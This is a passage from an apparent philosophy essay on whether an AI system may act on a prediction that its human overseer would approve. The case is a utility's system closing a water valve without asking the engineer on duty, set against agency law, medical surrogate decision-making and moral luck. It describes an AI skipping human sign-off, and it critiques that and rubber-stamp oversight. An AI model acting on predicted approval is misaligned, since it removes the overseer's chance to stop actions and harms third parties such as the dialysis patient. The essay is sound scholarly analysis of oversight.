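The first premise is true if the prediction was correct. If the prediction was wrong, the premise is false and the utility's argument fails, even if the second premise is true.

If the engineer had no settled answer for the system to predict, whether the engineer would have approved depends on how the system would have worded its request. A system could then make it true that the engineer would have approved by choosing a leading question, but it would be strange if that made closing the valve permissible.

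The careless engineer causes the most trouble for the argument, which seems good only if "approve" changes meaning between the two premises. If it means that she would have tapped the button, the first premise is true of her, but the second implies that whatever she would tap without reading is permissible, which nobody should accept. If it means that she would have agreed after thinking about it, the second premise is more plausible, but her habits are no longer evidence for the first.

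Enoch discusses a similar case, in which a devout but weak-willed Christian Scientist would have given in and asked for a blood transfusion had he been conscious. Enoch says he doesn't know what the doctor should do when the man is unconscious, but suspects that both the faith and the lapse count for something. The same question arises for an engineer who believes in phoning clinics but would have tapped "approve" at three in the morning without doing so. A developer that trains an AI on her clicks has chosen to follow her lapse rather than her belief.

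Even a correct prediction that someone would approve an action if asked may not justify taking it without asking. Enoch borrows an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which an absent colleague would lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Similarly, the engineer might have approved closing the valve but still object to a system closing it without telling her, perhaps because she would have warned the clinic first. The action that needs justifying is closing the valve without asking her, and a model trained on her answers to requests has no examples of her judging that.

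### The fact and the evidence for it

Whether the first premise is true depends on the engineer, and the system has only evidence for it, such as her past clicks, her messages and the choices of people like her. That evidence may have been excellent even in the case where the prediction was wrong. In the case where the prediction was correct, the system may have been right by luck, because its only evidence was forty routine closures that had nothing to do with clinics or substations.

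As it stands, the second premise makes justification depend on whether the person would in fact have approved. On that premise, the lucky closure was permissible and the well-supported one wasn't. Whoever relied on good evidence made a reasonable mistake and has an excuse, but that doesn't make the closure right.

Dworkin's doctor has "every reason to think" that the man would consent, and the man loses nothing because he *would* have consented. The difference between those two statements rarely matters with one doctor and one patient, but it matters more for software that acts all day. Suppose a system acts whenever its well-calibrated confidence of approval is at least 95%. In a thousand actions, as many as fifty could lack even hypothetical approval, and they would go unidentified because nobody asks the engineer.

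The utility could weaken the second premise to say that an action is permissible if the overseer would *probably* approve. As in Christiano's bridge example, the probability required depends on how bad the mistakes would be. Here other people bear the consequences of those mistakes, so the engineer's preferences can't settle what probability is enough. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that agents could learn what users want and ask only when they leave the expected path, but it treats the threshold for asking as an open question.

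A careful engineer's predicted approval can be used more modestly, as some evidence that closing the valve is sensible. Enoch notes that people who ask "What would Jesus do?" needn't believe that his doing something makes it right; they may simply take him as a reliable guide. But a system that has the network map and the clinic's hours can weigh them directly, and one that lacks them will be bad at predicting what an informed person would say.

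The prediction is useful mainly where her past decisions reflect knowledge that the system can't get otherwise. If she has refused every Tuesday for a year to close this valve, the system should leave it open on Tuesdays even if it can't determine why.

### If she would have been wrong to refuse

With a substation about to flood, the engineer might have had no defensible reason to refuse permission. Perhaps nobody needs to wait for permission that the engineer was morally obliged to give.

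*Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (Estlund, 2005) bases a theory of authority on a similar idea. Most people accept that some consent is void, such as consent extracted by force. Estlund proposes that wrongful refusals are void too, and calls the resulting basis for authority *normative consent*. In Estlund's example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Refusing would be despicable, so Estlund concludes that Joe is under her authority even if he refuses, just as if he had agreed.

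Estlund himself limits the idea. If I wrongly refuse to let you touch me, you normally still may not touch me. He would need a separate argument to show that an engineer's wrongful refusal is void in the way Joe's is.

Frank, in *Against Normative Consent* (2016), poses a dilemma about the duty to obey the law that also fits the valve well. When a duty already settles exactly what I must do, requiring my consent is pointless. For example, I must not kill you for pleasure, whether or not I have promised not to. Other duties leave room for choice. If I have agreed to lend each neighbour one garden tool a month, I must lend something, but a neighbour can't demand the hedge trimmer in particular.

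If closing this valve at once was the only decent option, the emergency justified it and the engineer's approval was irrelevant. If she could have closed a different valve, or phoned the clinic and closed this one ten minutes later, then her duty to deal with the leak left her to choose among these options, and the system made that choice in her place.

### The patient's claim

Even if the engineer had read the request carefully and approved it, the second premise would be doubtful. In *Defective Normative Powers* (2022), Renzo describes someone who lends his car to a friend who is late for a flight. The owner has waived his own right that the friend not take the car, but taking it might still be wrong if the trip isn't important and the owner's family will badly miss the car.

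The engineer had less to waive than the car owner did, because the water wasn't hers. The patient had the claim against losing the supply that kept the dialysis machine running. The engineer couldn't waive that claim by approving the closure, so her likely approval couldn't waive it either. If her actual approval were enough to make any closure permissible, she could authorise harm to strangers.

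Closing the valve may still have been right in the case where the prediction was correct. If so, it was right because the harm the flood would have done outweighed the danger to the patient, and it would have been equally right if the engineer had foolishly refused. The utility's rules may have required her approval, but that approval did not outweigh the patient's claim.

If anyone's hypothetical consent matters here, it is the patient's, which the system never estimated. The utility might say that every customer would have agreed beforehand to emergency closures, since a burst main threatens everybody. Dworkin rejected arguments of this form. Before a race, the holder of a ticket on a longshot might gladly sell it for twice what he paid, but that doesn't entitle you to take it from him at that price when the horse is about to win. Similarly, agreeing to emergency closures may have been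 in the patient's interest before anyone knew where the pipe would leak, but a closure may not be in their interest once the machine is running. A supply contract in which customers actually accepted emergency closures would give the utility a better case, at least if it had also told them to expect no warning.

### What approval adds when the harm falls on others

An approval that can't waive the patient's claim may still be worth requiring, because it can give someone a chance to stop the closure. How well it works as a check depends on how much attention the approver pays. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a classification of human roles in running AI systems, holds that a person who rubber-stamps a system's outputs provides no meaningful oversight. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, similarly distinguishes ceremonial sign-off from a review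 in which someone questions the evidence.

If the engineer would have approved without reading, replacing her with a prediction removes no working check. Software can even filter better than people, as Claude Code's classifier did when it blocked many more dangerous commands than the human testers refused. But the classifier actually blocked those commands, and a refusal that the engineer only *would* have given stops nothing. Enoch makes the general point that hypothetical consent presumably has no causal effects because it isn't actual.

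A filter also can't supply information that only she has. If a friend who works at the clinic had told her that afternoon about a late session, she would have taken it into account when asked about the valve, but a model of her built from last month's decisions would have missed it.

The engineer's approval can also be a reason for others to act, partly because she is likely to be right and partly because she is in charge. Estlund's example of a flight attendant illustrates the second reason. The attendant orders Joe to fetch bandages, and Joe correctly believes that finding fresh water should come first. Unless the stakes are especially high, he should still fetch the bandages. Similarly, if the engineer has told a repair crew to close the north valve, they should usually close it, even if closing the south valve would be slightly better.

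A prediction of her choice can substitute for her expertise to the extent that it is accurate, but it doesn't have the authority of an order. If the system only predicts that she would choose the north valve, and the south valve is better, there is no reason to choose the north one.

By approving the closure, the engineer can also take responsibility for it, which here means agreeing to be the person who explains it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets several conditions for human control, including that people can trace a system's behaviour to a human who understood it and could influence it. An engineer who read the request meets that condition, but one whose approval the system only predicted does not. A more accurate prediction would not change this, because correctly predicting that someone would take responsibility does not mean they have taken it.

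Someone else, such as a manager at the utility, could accept responsibility in her place for every closure made on a prediction, after seeing how often the predictions fail and which customers depend on which valves. That would be a given judgment, but about a policy rather than tonight's valve. The patient would have the same claim against it as against the engineer's judgment.

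## Acting on presumed wishes in agency law and medicine

People acted on each other's presumed wishes long before software did. For example, a buyer orders goods that an employer would surely want, or a daughter tells a surgeon what her unconscious father would choose. Agency law and medical ethics allow both, but only under conditions that an AI system closing a valve mostly doesn't meet.

### What an agent may assume

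In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarises the American rules, which judges often follow. Agents have *actual authority* when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has expressed to them in words or by conduct, that the principal wishes them to act as they do.

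An agent's belief about what the principal wants has to be reasonable, but it doesn't have to be true. If a principal gives a muddled instruction and the agent reads it sensibly, the agent has authority even if the principal meant something else.

Authority also covers whatever is necessary or incidental to the job. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of an agent who must drive a package across the country and may buy petrol at the principal's expense. In another example, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books, so Adam may sign a purchase agreement. But if the seller bullied Paul at school and has slipped in a clause that sends Paul's claims about the bullying to arbitration, Adam has no authority to agree to that clause, because nobody would take a request to buy books as permission to give up a trial over something unrelated. In 2018, a court likewise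 found that a patient's tax and estate lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement included in a hospital's admission form.

Agents still have to work out what the principal would want. DeMott (2015), who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes the duty in *Defining agency and its scope* as interpreting instructions the way the agent reasonably understands the principal *would* wish at the time the agent decides what to do. One example in writing on agency concerns the owner of a menagerie who tells her buyer, "Buy no more horses." Whether that covers a zebra depends on why she said it. It probably does if her stables are full, but if she is bored with horses, a zebra may be just what she wants. The buyer has to imagine her answer to a question she never considered, but he does so to understand something she said. If she had given him no instructions about animals at all,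 he would have no authority to buy the zebra, however sure he was that she would love it.

Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent's actual authority ends once circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent. So an agent who should expect a refusal loses authority even if the principal hasn't said no, but expecting approval doesn't give an agent authority. Suppose the engineer has left a standing instruction to close the valve whenever pressure drops, and a dialysis clinic then appears on the network map. Under these rules, a human operator who saw the map and knew the engineer would object could no longer rely on the instruction.

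The engineer's forty earlier approvals are harder to classify, because people can also express wishes through their conduct. But she gave each approval in reply to a request, so the approvals are at least as good evidence that she expects to be asked as that she wants the forty-first closure to go ahead without her.

However, the engineer is another of the utility's agents, not the principal. By switching prediction on, the utility manifested its own wish for the system to close valves when it expects her approval. An operator with those instructions would have actual authority from the utility even if the engineer had never heard of the arrangement. Under agency law, the utility can therefore say that it authorised the closure, but not that the engineer did.

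### When the agent guesses wrong

A wrong guess can still bind the principal. *Apparent authority* exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to the principal's words or conduct. Suppose the menagerie owner has sent the same buyer to the same dealer for years, then privately tells him to stop buying horses. He buys one anyway from the dealer, who doesn't know about the change. The owner has to pay for the horse, but she can recover her loss from the buyer because he had a duty to stay within his actual authority.

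If the dealer had no good reason to think that the buyer had authority to act for her, she owes the dealer nothing, and the dealer will usually have a claim against the buyer for presenting himself as authorised. The buyer avoids liability only if he read her instructions reasonably, because he then had actual authority and she bears the cost of the misunderstanding.

She can also adopt the purchase afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. This has the same effect as authorising it beforehand. She generally has to know the important facts for ratification to bind her, and she can't keep the horse while rejecting the price. The principal has to make the decision herself, even though ratification resembles a prediction coming true. Until she ratifies the purchase, an agent who bought the horse hoping she would like it bears the risk that she won't.

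If the utility's managers read the log in the morning and decide that the system did well, they can ratify the closure on the utility's behalf. The dialysis patient would still have a claim, because ratification can't reduce rights that outsiders already have. The rules on authority also mostly concern who is party to a contract. For injuries, the American Law Institute's rule is that employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. If a human operator had carelessly closed the valve, the utility would be liable to the patient whether or not the engineer would have approved.

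### An agent that owes nothing

These rules describe dealings between persons, a term that in law includes companies. A program that isn't a legal person can't consent to act for anyone. It also owes no loyalty, which DeMott treats as part of what defines an agency relationship. In 2013 the US Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California ballot measure were not agents of the state, partly because they owed its people no duty of loyalty and partly because no one controlled how they argued the case. A valve system is under somebody's control, so it meets the requirement that the sponsors most plainly failed, but it has no duties to anyone.

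A court can avoid this problem by treating the program as a tool, so that closing the valve counts as the utility's own act. But the agency rules then lose one of their safeguards. A human buyer who guesses has a reason to be careful and to check with the person he is buying for, because he may have to pay for the horse himself. The program can't pay, so the loss stays with the utility unless its contract with the developer, or a statute on AI liability, shifts it.

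The loyalty rules would also have covered conflicts of interest, which the authority rules miss. According to DeMott, a principal can consent broadly and in advance to an agent's deals, and that consent can still bind her after she changes her mind. Consent to disloyal conduct has to be much narrower. It must concern a specific act, or a type of act the principal could expect, and the agent must first disclose every fact that would reasonably affect her judgment. If a principal told a human agent to go ahead whenever the agent was sure she would agree, that could authorise many actions, but it would not excuse an agent who secretly earned a fee on each one. A developer that charges by the completed task has a similar interest in a predictor that readily predicts approval, and nothing in agency law obliges the program to disclose that interest to its user.

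### Deciding for a patient who can't

An agent's authority normally ends when the agent learns that the principal has permanently lost the capacity to decide, unless a written document keeps it in force. This fits DeMott's view that an agent extends the principal rather than replacing her, since a principal who can no longer give instructions leaves the agent nothing to extend. Medicine needs rules for this situation. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults lacked the capacity to decide when an important decision was due.

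Doctors and families usually follow an order of priority. Patients who can decide for themselves do so. If a patient can't, others follow any instructions the patient gave beforehand, ideally in a document called an advance directive. Without such instructions, a surrogate, often a relative, tries to make the decision the patient would have made, which is called *substituted judgment*. If nobody knows enough about the patient to attempt this, doctors and families choose what would be best for the patient.

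Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, split substituted judgment into a factual question (what would this patient have decided?) and a moral claim that others should then do it. The utility's argument has the same two premises, but in medicine substituted judgment is a fallback. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock to explain why it ranks below an advance directive. An advance directive is better evidence of what the patient wants, and it is also a decision, which carries a moral weight that even an accurate guess about the patient's preferences lacks.

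Surrogates' guesses about what patients would want are not very accurate. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed studies that put hypothetical cases to patients and their surrogates separately, and found that the surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't significantly help. A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median agreement of 71%, with individual studies ranging from 33% to 100%.

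### Predicting what the patient would choose

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed that a statistical model might do at least as well. Their Patient Preference Predictor would use a survey of thousands of people's treatment preferences to find patterns by age, religion, education and other traits. For a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer and a chest infection, it would estimate whether most people like her want intensive care.

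Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares the use of these predictors with an old puzzle about courts, in which a blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in town, but a somewhat reliable witness says that this one belonged to its rival. Jane should win against Blue Bus on these numbers, since a civil court only needs her claim to be more likely than not. Most American courts would still rule against her, even if the company ran 999 of every 1,000 blue buses, because they want some evidence about the particular bus that hit her.

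In the medical counterpart, a patient's advance directive refuses palliative care, but the hospital gives it anyway because 99.94% of people like the patient want it and people sometimes misjudge their own preferences. Nobody has proposed using a predictor this way. But if the figures are right, the patient is more likely to get what they really want, so it is hard to say what would be wrong with it.

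Sharadin doubts that a hospital using such predictions must be treating the patient's choice as a product of age and schooling, which would be an affront to their autonomy. A dinner guest who has read that public-radio listeners tend to prefer wine to ale might bring wine for a host who listens to public radio. The guest needn't think that listening to the radio determined the host's choice, and the host would be wrong to take offence once the guest had explained. Sharadin concludes only that anyone troubled by bare statistics in court should also be troubled by them in hospital, but leans towards thinking that neither worry is justified on reflection.

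Choosing a host's wine from statistics about other people's tastes doesn't show that statistics are enough when more is at stake, because little depends on a bottle of wine. Someone choosing for a host with a dangerous allergy should phone first, however strong the correlation. Relying on an AI that predicts an engineer's decision about a valve from other engineers' clicks is harder to justify than a hospital's reliance on survey data when it has nothing else, because better evidence is available from the person on duty.

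Modellers who rely on bare statistics also have a good deal of freedom. In *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions* (2019), Sharadin points out that they must decide which facts about a patient to include and how much weight to give each, and that several answers may be equally reasonable. Two equally reasonable models could presumably disagree about the same patient, and nothing about the patient would show which to follow.

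### Models built from a patient's own words

To answer the complaint about group statistics, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a *personalised* predictor in 2024. They would further train a large language model on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records, then use it to predict what the patient would choose. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends the idea against its critics, though nobody had finished and tested a full version by then. It cites a prototype that another group built with different methods, which predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy, roughly the same as human surrogates.

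They are more hopeful about a study that simulated 1,052 people from two-hour interviews and reached "about 85%". This means the simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat, for example, 80% of their answers, the simulations get $0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68$ of them right, which would again make them as accurate as the surrogates. People's inconsistency also suggests that some of the simulations' errors can't be eliminated, because there isn't always a stable answer to predict.

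Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects to the personalised predictor with a dilemma. Alice is unconscious after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be paralysed. Suppose that a month ago she wrote to a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. The predictor would probably predict that she'd refuse life support, but her family could read the message themselves and see when she wrote it, to whom, and how seriously. Suppose instead that she never wrote anything relevant. The predictor would still produce an answer, but it could draw only on patterns in other people's text, and her family couldn't distinguish this answer from one based on her own words.

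Alice's real record would probably be mixed. For most of her life she belonged to a church that forbids withdrawing life support, and she often said so. Lately she has confided doubts to a friend while still appearing devout to her family. A model trained on all of it will tend to repeat whatever she said most often. Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a search tool that finds her relevant statements on both sides and shows them word for word, with dates and sources. Marchegiani admits that this exposes more of her private life. It also leaves the family with a harder decision.

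Earp and colleagues published their defence a month before Marchegiani's paper, but part of it bears on the dilemma. They suggest that a prediction could come with reasons, such as an email in which the patient, writing about a friend's father who had had a stroke, said he would never want to live like that. People could then judge whether the email was a good reason. They concede quite a lot here, because once the family has to find and read the email, the prediction adds little to it. Their better argument is that the alternatives are poor. Most people never write an advance directive despite decades of encouragement, some patients have no relatives to speak for them, and no method can give certainty about the wishes of someone who can't be asked.

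I think Marchegiani's dilemma is strongest when the evidence consists of statements and weaker when it consists of habits. A patient may have refused every drug that caused drowsiness for twenty years without explaining why, and a model could pick up a pattern that no single excerpt shows. But that is a reason to show families the pattern along with the evidence, rather than only a verdict.

A search tool would suit the control room too. If the engineer once wrote, "Phone the clinic before touching that valve," the system should find that message and follow it. A predictor trained on her forty approvals could easily give those approvals more weight than the message.

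### Who still decides

Almost all of these proposals leave a person in charge. Rid and Wendler described three uses for their predictor: it could inform a discussion, set a default that holds unless a surrogate objects, or set a stronger default that only compelling evidence of a conflict with the patient's values can override. Earp and colleagues want hospital policies to ensure that surrogates and the medical team remain responsible for treatment decisions. Marchegiani leaves the decision to the next of kin, in consultation with the clinicians.

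In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of a predictor, but a recurring view was that surrogates should decide how to use it. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, report a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want a predictor to play a part if an accident left them unable to decide. The legal status of these predictors remains unsettled.

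Funer and Hempeler describe the exception, a proposal to give an "autonomy algorithm" the authority to decide for patients who have no legally authorised surrogate. Even this proposal would apply only when neither the patient nor anyone entitled to speak for the patient is available. The valve system goes further than Rid and Wendler's strong default because nobody sees its prediction in time to object, even though the engineer is on duty and can be reached by phone.

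### Unable to ask, or choosing not to

Whether a predictor reduces errors depends on what it replaces. In medicine, it would replace the judgment of surrogates, who misjudge a patient's wishes about a third of the time. A predictor that was right 90% of the time would reduce the errors in 100 decisions from about 32 to 10. The valve predictor would replace asking the engineer. If the aim is to do what she would say, asking her produces no errors, so a predictor with the same 90% accuracy would add ten errors per 100 decisions.

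Doctors have to ask a patient who can answer, however good their prediction of the answer. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah, a 12-year-old whose story follows a real British case. She refused a heart transplant and insisted she wouldn't change her mind. The real girl later did, had the operation, and at 18 said she was glad. A good enough predictor might have foreseen this. Wilkinson and colleagues think such a forecast could be one factor in judging what is best for a young patient who doesn't yet have full capacity. But if a patient has capacity and refuses, operating anyway would ordinarily be wrong and might be assault.

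Agency law has drawn a similar line. An older American Restatement let agents go beyond their instructions in an unforeseen emergency to save the principal from a serious loss, but only if contacting the principal was impracticable. In *Springer v Great Western Railway*, an English case from about a century ago, a railway sold a load of tomatoes on the spot because they were going bad after a storm and a strike had delayed them. Selling may well have been sensible, but the railway had to pay damages because it could have contacted the owner first.

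The valve system is in the same position as the railway if the engineer could have answered before the delay did serious damage. Acting on a prediction is then harder to excuse, especially if the action could injure someone or be difficult to undo. Even if the flood left no time to ask first, the system should have called her at once, since she could have warned the clinic or reopened the valve. Doctors similarly treat what can't wait and leave the rest until the patient wakes up.

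Asking her about every harmless pressure adjustment would only add to approval fatigue. For small, reversible adjustments, a standing instruction is better than a prediction, because she can give that instruction herself.

A utility can also cause the unavailability it later relies on. If it puts one engineer in charge of so many systems that she can't reply in time, or sends urgent requests to a phone that has no signal in the pump house, then she really is out of reach on the night of the leak. But unlike the surgeon, who had no part in making the patient unconscious, the utility chose its staffing and its phones, so it can't use her silence as an excuse in the same way.

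## Blaming an overseer for what they would have approved

Even if the engineer's predicted approval can't justify closing the valve, the utility could still use it to divide the blame. Suppose an engineer at another utility approved a similar closure without reading the request, and a patient was harmed. She would deserve blame. If the engineer in our example would have done the same, it can seem unfair to blame one and not the other because of how a system happened to work.

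In steps, the argument is:

1. How much blame people deserve depends on the quality of their will, such as how much they care about not harming others.
2. Luck, meaning anything outside a person's control, can't change how much blame that person deserves.
3. Whether the system asked the engineer was luck for her.
4. If it had asked, she would have approved.
5. So she deserves as much blame as if she had approved.

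Even if an overseer deserves as much blame for an action they would have approved as for one they did approve, that may be no blame at all. An engineer who would have weighed the clinic against the substation and rightly approved would have done nothing wrong. The argument matters for the careless engineer, who would have tapped "approve" without reading.

### Georg and the truck

We seem to let luck affect blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, we blame murderers more than people who attempted murder, even if the attempt failed because the victim tripped just as the bullet arrived. One tempting reply is that people are responsible for their intentions rather than the outcomes, and the intentions were the same in both cases.

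Michael Zimmerman took this line of thought much further in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002). Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, discusses Zimmerman's example of two assassins. George shoots and kills his target. Georg is just like him, but can't take the shot because a truck blocks his view. Zimmerman holds that they are equally blameworthy, because Georg would have freely killed his target given the chance.

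Georg at least tried, which makes his case unlike the engineer's. In *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility*, Hartman applies Zimmerman's view to a closer case, from Judith Jarvis Thomson. Two judges would each take a bribe if offered it, but only one is ever offered one. The view implies that they deserve the same degree of blame.

Zimmerman separates the degree of a person's responsibility from its scope, which is what the person is responsible *for*. Sally drives home drunk and hits a kerb. In another version of the story, she also kills a pedestrian. She is equally blameworthy in both versions, but responsible for more in the second. A judge who would have taken a bribe but never got an offer isn't to blame for taking one. He is blameworthy "tout court", without being blameworthy for any particular act.

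So even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't make the engineer responsible for closing the valve or for the patient's injury. The prediction also plays no role in the argument. It would be true that she would have approved even if the utility had never installed a predictor, and the same may be true of a colleague who was off duty that night. If the utility uses the argument against her, it must also use it against every other engineer who would have tapped "approve".

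### The will she had

Blame does respond to people's will. We resent someone who steps on our foot on purpose and forgive someone who stumbles. But the engineer had no attitude to the valve that night, so the argument works only if blame also responds to the will she would have had if the system had asked her.

Hartman gives an example of such blame. Charles enjoys gambling but has never been reckless. If he lost his job, he would gamble away the family's savings. His wife Jan somehow knows this, and resents him for it while he still has his job. Hartman finds this absurd. To blame someone is partly to protest against an attitude, and Charles doesn't have the attitude Jan is protesting against. He thinks gambling away one's savings is wrong, and he has no intention of doing it.

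The careless engineer isn't quite in Charles's position. If she has approved a hundred requests unread, her colleagues can object to something she actually does. But then they are blaming her for those hundred approvals, not for the next one, which she never gave.

### Whether luck can change blame

Zimmerman accepts that his view "opens up the floodgates" on who is responsible. Hartman thinks this is reason enough to reject it, because there are endless situations in which any of us would act badly. On Zimmerman's view, we would therefore all be blameworthy without limit, and what we actually did could barely change how blameworthy we are. A mild-mannered woman who would have organised a genocide in some remote situation would be as blameworthy as someone who actually organised one.

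Another philosopher, Rik Peels, counts only what a person would do in situations that could easily have arisen. This restriction avoids some of the strange results, though Hartman argues that it keeps others, since an ordinary man might easily have suffered a loss that would have driven him to murder. It wouldn't help the engineer either, because a request to close the valve could very easily have reached her.

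The main reason for keeping luck out of blame is that it seems unfair to blame one judge more than the other when neither chose whether to receive an offer. Hanna and Hartman reply that we can hold both judges to the same standard by blaming people only for what they actually do. The two sides disagree about whether it should matter that only one judge took a bribe, so calling the unequal blame unfair doesn't settle the dispute.

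Hanna says that Enoch and Marmor's *The Case Against Moral Luck* explains our reluctance to blame people like Georg by the difficulty of knowing what they would have done. If that were the whole explanation, a good enough predictor would remove the difficulty, and we should start blaming people for what it predicts they would have done.

Hanna's best counterexample involves no such uncertainty. Jimmy has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he takes another route. It would be odd to blame him as if he had broken his promise. Limiting such blame to what people would do in situations they can't control makes the problem worse. If the McDonald's closed down, Jimmy could no longer control whether he drove past it while it was open, and he would then be as blameworthy as a promise-breaker.

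An engineer could behave like Jimmy. She might know that she approves anything at three in the morning, and arrange for a colleague to handle her requests at night. A predictor trained on her past decisions would still forecast a "yes", and if the system acted on that forecast, it would reproduce the careless approval she had taken steps to prevent.

Hanna also points out that Georg is determined to kill, and the truck frustrates his plan. This probably explains much of the intuition that he is as bad as George. The engineer had no plan that the valve could frustrate, so the case that makes Zimmerman's view most attractive is a poor guide to her case.

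### Whether being asked was luck

The engineer had no control over whether the system asked her, at least if the utility switched prediction on. For her, that makes the result luck in the philosophers' sense. But the developer and the utility chose when the system would skip her, whereas nobody parked the truck to spare Georg a decision, so calling the result "luck" is misleading when describing their part in it.

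The system skipped the careless engineer because her record suggested she would say yes. If she had read her requests and refused the bad ones, it might have asked her about this one. So whether it asked was not entirely luck for her either, which is a reason to look at her earlier conduct directly.

### Whether there is a fact about her answer

Being asked can change what a person thinks. A request might fully wake the engineer, mention the clinic, or remind her that she will have to explain the decision. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, predicting that every tester would approve would have been right about 86% of the time, but wrong about the testers who were paying attention.

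There may also be no fact about what the overseer would have approved. Philosophers call statements about what someone would freely do in a given situation *counterfactuals of freedom*. In *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, a paper on an old dispute about what God knows, Adams (1977) argues that such statements can't be true.

In the First Book of Samuel, David is staying in the city of Keilah and hears that King Saul plans to besiege it. He asks God whether Saul will come, and whether the men of Keilah will hand David over to him. God answers yes to both, so David leaves, and neither happens. Jesuit theologians took the story to show that God knows what people would freely do in situations that never arise.

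Adams asks what could make it true that Saul would have besieged the city if David had stayed. The siege itself can't, because it never happened, and neither can a cause that made it inevitable, because then Saul would not have been free in the sense Adams has in mind. Saul's intentions and character are the best candidates left, but free people sometimes change their minds or act out of character, so these can make it true only that Saul would *probably* have besieged the city. That was enough to make leaving wise, but it would have been strange for David to resent the men of Keilah for a betrayal that never took place.

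The engineer's habits likewise make it true at most that she would probably have approved. They may not support even that if she had never considered anything like the choice between a clinic and a substation. Adams denies that one of the two statements "she would have approved" and "she would not have approved" must be true. It may be right to say only that she might have approved and might not have.

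This *grounding objection* is controversial. Some philosophers deny that such statements need anything in the world to make them true. *Hasker on Divine Knowledge* (1992) argues that they do have grounds and can be true or false. The objection also assumes that earlier causes don't determine free choices, whereas compatibilists think a choice can be both free and determined. On that view, the engineer's brain and the exact circumstances might settle how she would have answered.

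Hartman shows why Zimmerman can't easily defend his argument this way. The causes that determine the overseer's answer reach back before she was born, so they are outside her control. If they can affect how much blame she deserves, then so can luck, which contradicts the argument's premise that it can't. And if her answer would have depended on how the request was worded, "she would have approved if asked" is neither clearly true nor clearly false, even for a compatibilist.

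### Blame on a percentage

Zimmerman answered people who doubt that there are facts about what someone would have done. If there was a 0.99 probability that Georg would have killed his target, then either Georg is 99% as responsible as George, or there is a 99% chance that he is equally responsible. Zimmerman leaned towards the second view.

Hanna replies that if Georg would only *probably* have fired, the truck isn't the only difference between him and George, because Georg might have held back anyway. If the truck moves away and Georg decides not to shoot, it is still true that he would probably have shot, yet nobody would call him 99% as responsible as a murderer. Similarly, if the predictor gives a 97% chance that the engineer will approve a request, and she then reads it and refuses, the prediction is no reason to blame her.

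A probability may be the wrong basis for blame. Buchak, in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014), distinguishes believing that something happened from having a *credence* in it, which is a degree of confidence. She argues that we blame people only if we believe they did wrong, and then in proportion to how bad the wrong was. If I am almost certain you stole a chocolate bar, I feel mildly indignant. If I think there is a 20% chance that you stole from a hungry orphan, I withhold my indignation rather than feel a fifth of what such a theft deserves.

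High confidence in a claim doesn't always justify believing it. In one of Buchak's examples, your phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were sitting. Suppose you know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The probability that Jake took it is then about 91%. You should bet on Jake if you have to bet, but you shouldn't conclude that he did it, and he could fairly complain if you accused him. Suppose instead that men and women steal equally often, but a witness who is right 90% of the time saw Jake take it. Your confidence should be slightly lower, but you may now believe that he took it and blame him.

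Buchak suggests the difference lies in what caused the evidence. If Jake stole the phone, his theft caused the witness's report or the guilty look on his face, but it didn't cause him to be a man. She holds that even if 99.9% of people like you steal, nobody may blame you on that basis alone.

Blaming the engineer on the basis of a prediction seems wrong even if the prediction relies on her own record instead of figures about a group. Enoch and Spectre consider evidence of this kind in *Statistical Resentment*. Suppose you know a colleague's dispositions so well that you can tell he is going to speak ill of you. Resenting him before he does it still seems wrong, much as it would be wrong to resent him because most people in the office gossip. Blaming the engineer is harder to defend, because she will never give the approval she is blamed for, whereas the colleague is going to speak ill of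 you.

By Buchak's test, no evidence could be good enough to blame the engineer for an approval she never gave, because it leaves none of the traces an act would, such as a log entry or a witness's memory. Her carelessness did cause her old clicks, so they can support the belief that she has been careless, and blame for that carelessness. But they can give only a probability that she would have approved this time.

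*Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, argues that statistics alone should be enough for a civil ruling or even a criminal conviction. But a court that accepted this would still be using statistics to establish what somebody did. Enoch and Spectre also note that a doctor would be negligent to ignore statistics when making a diagnosis. If a utility predicted that the engineer would approve actions carelessly, it could reasonably shorten her shifts, which would help her without condemning her.

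### Wanting what one is forced to do

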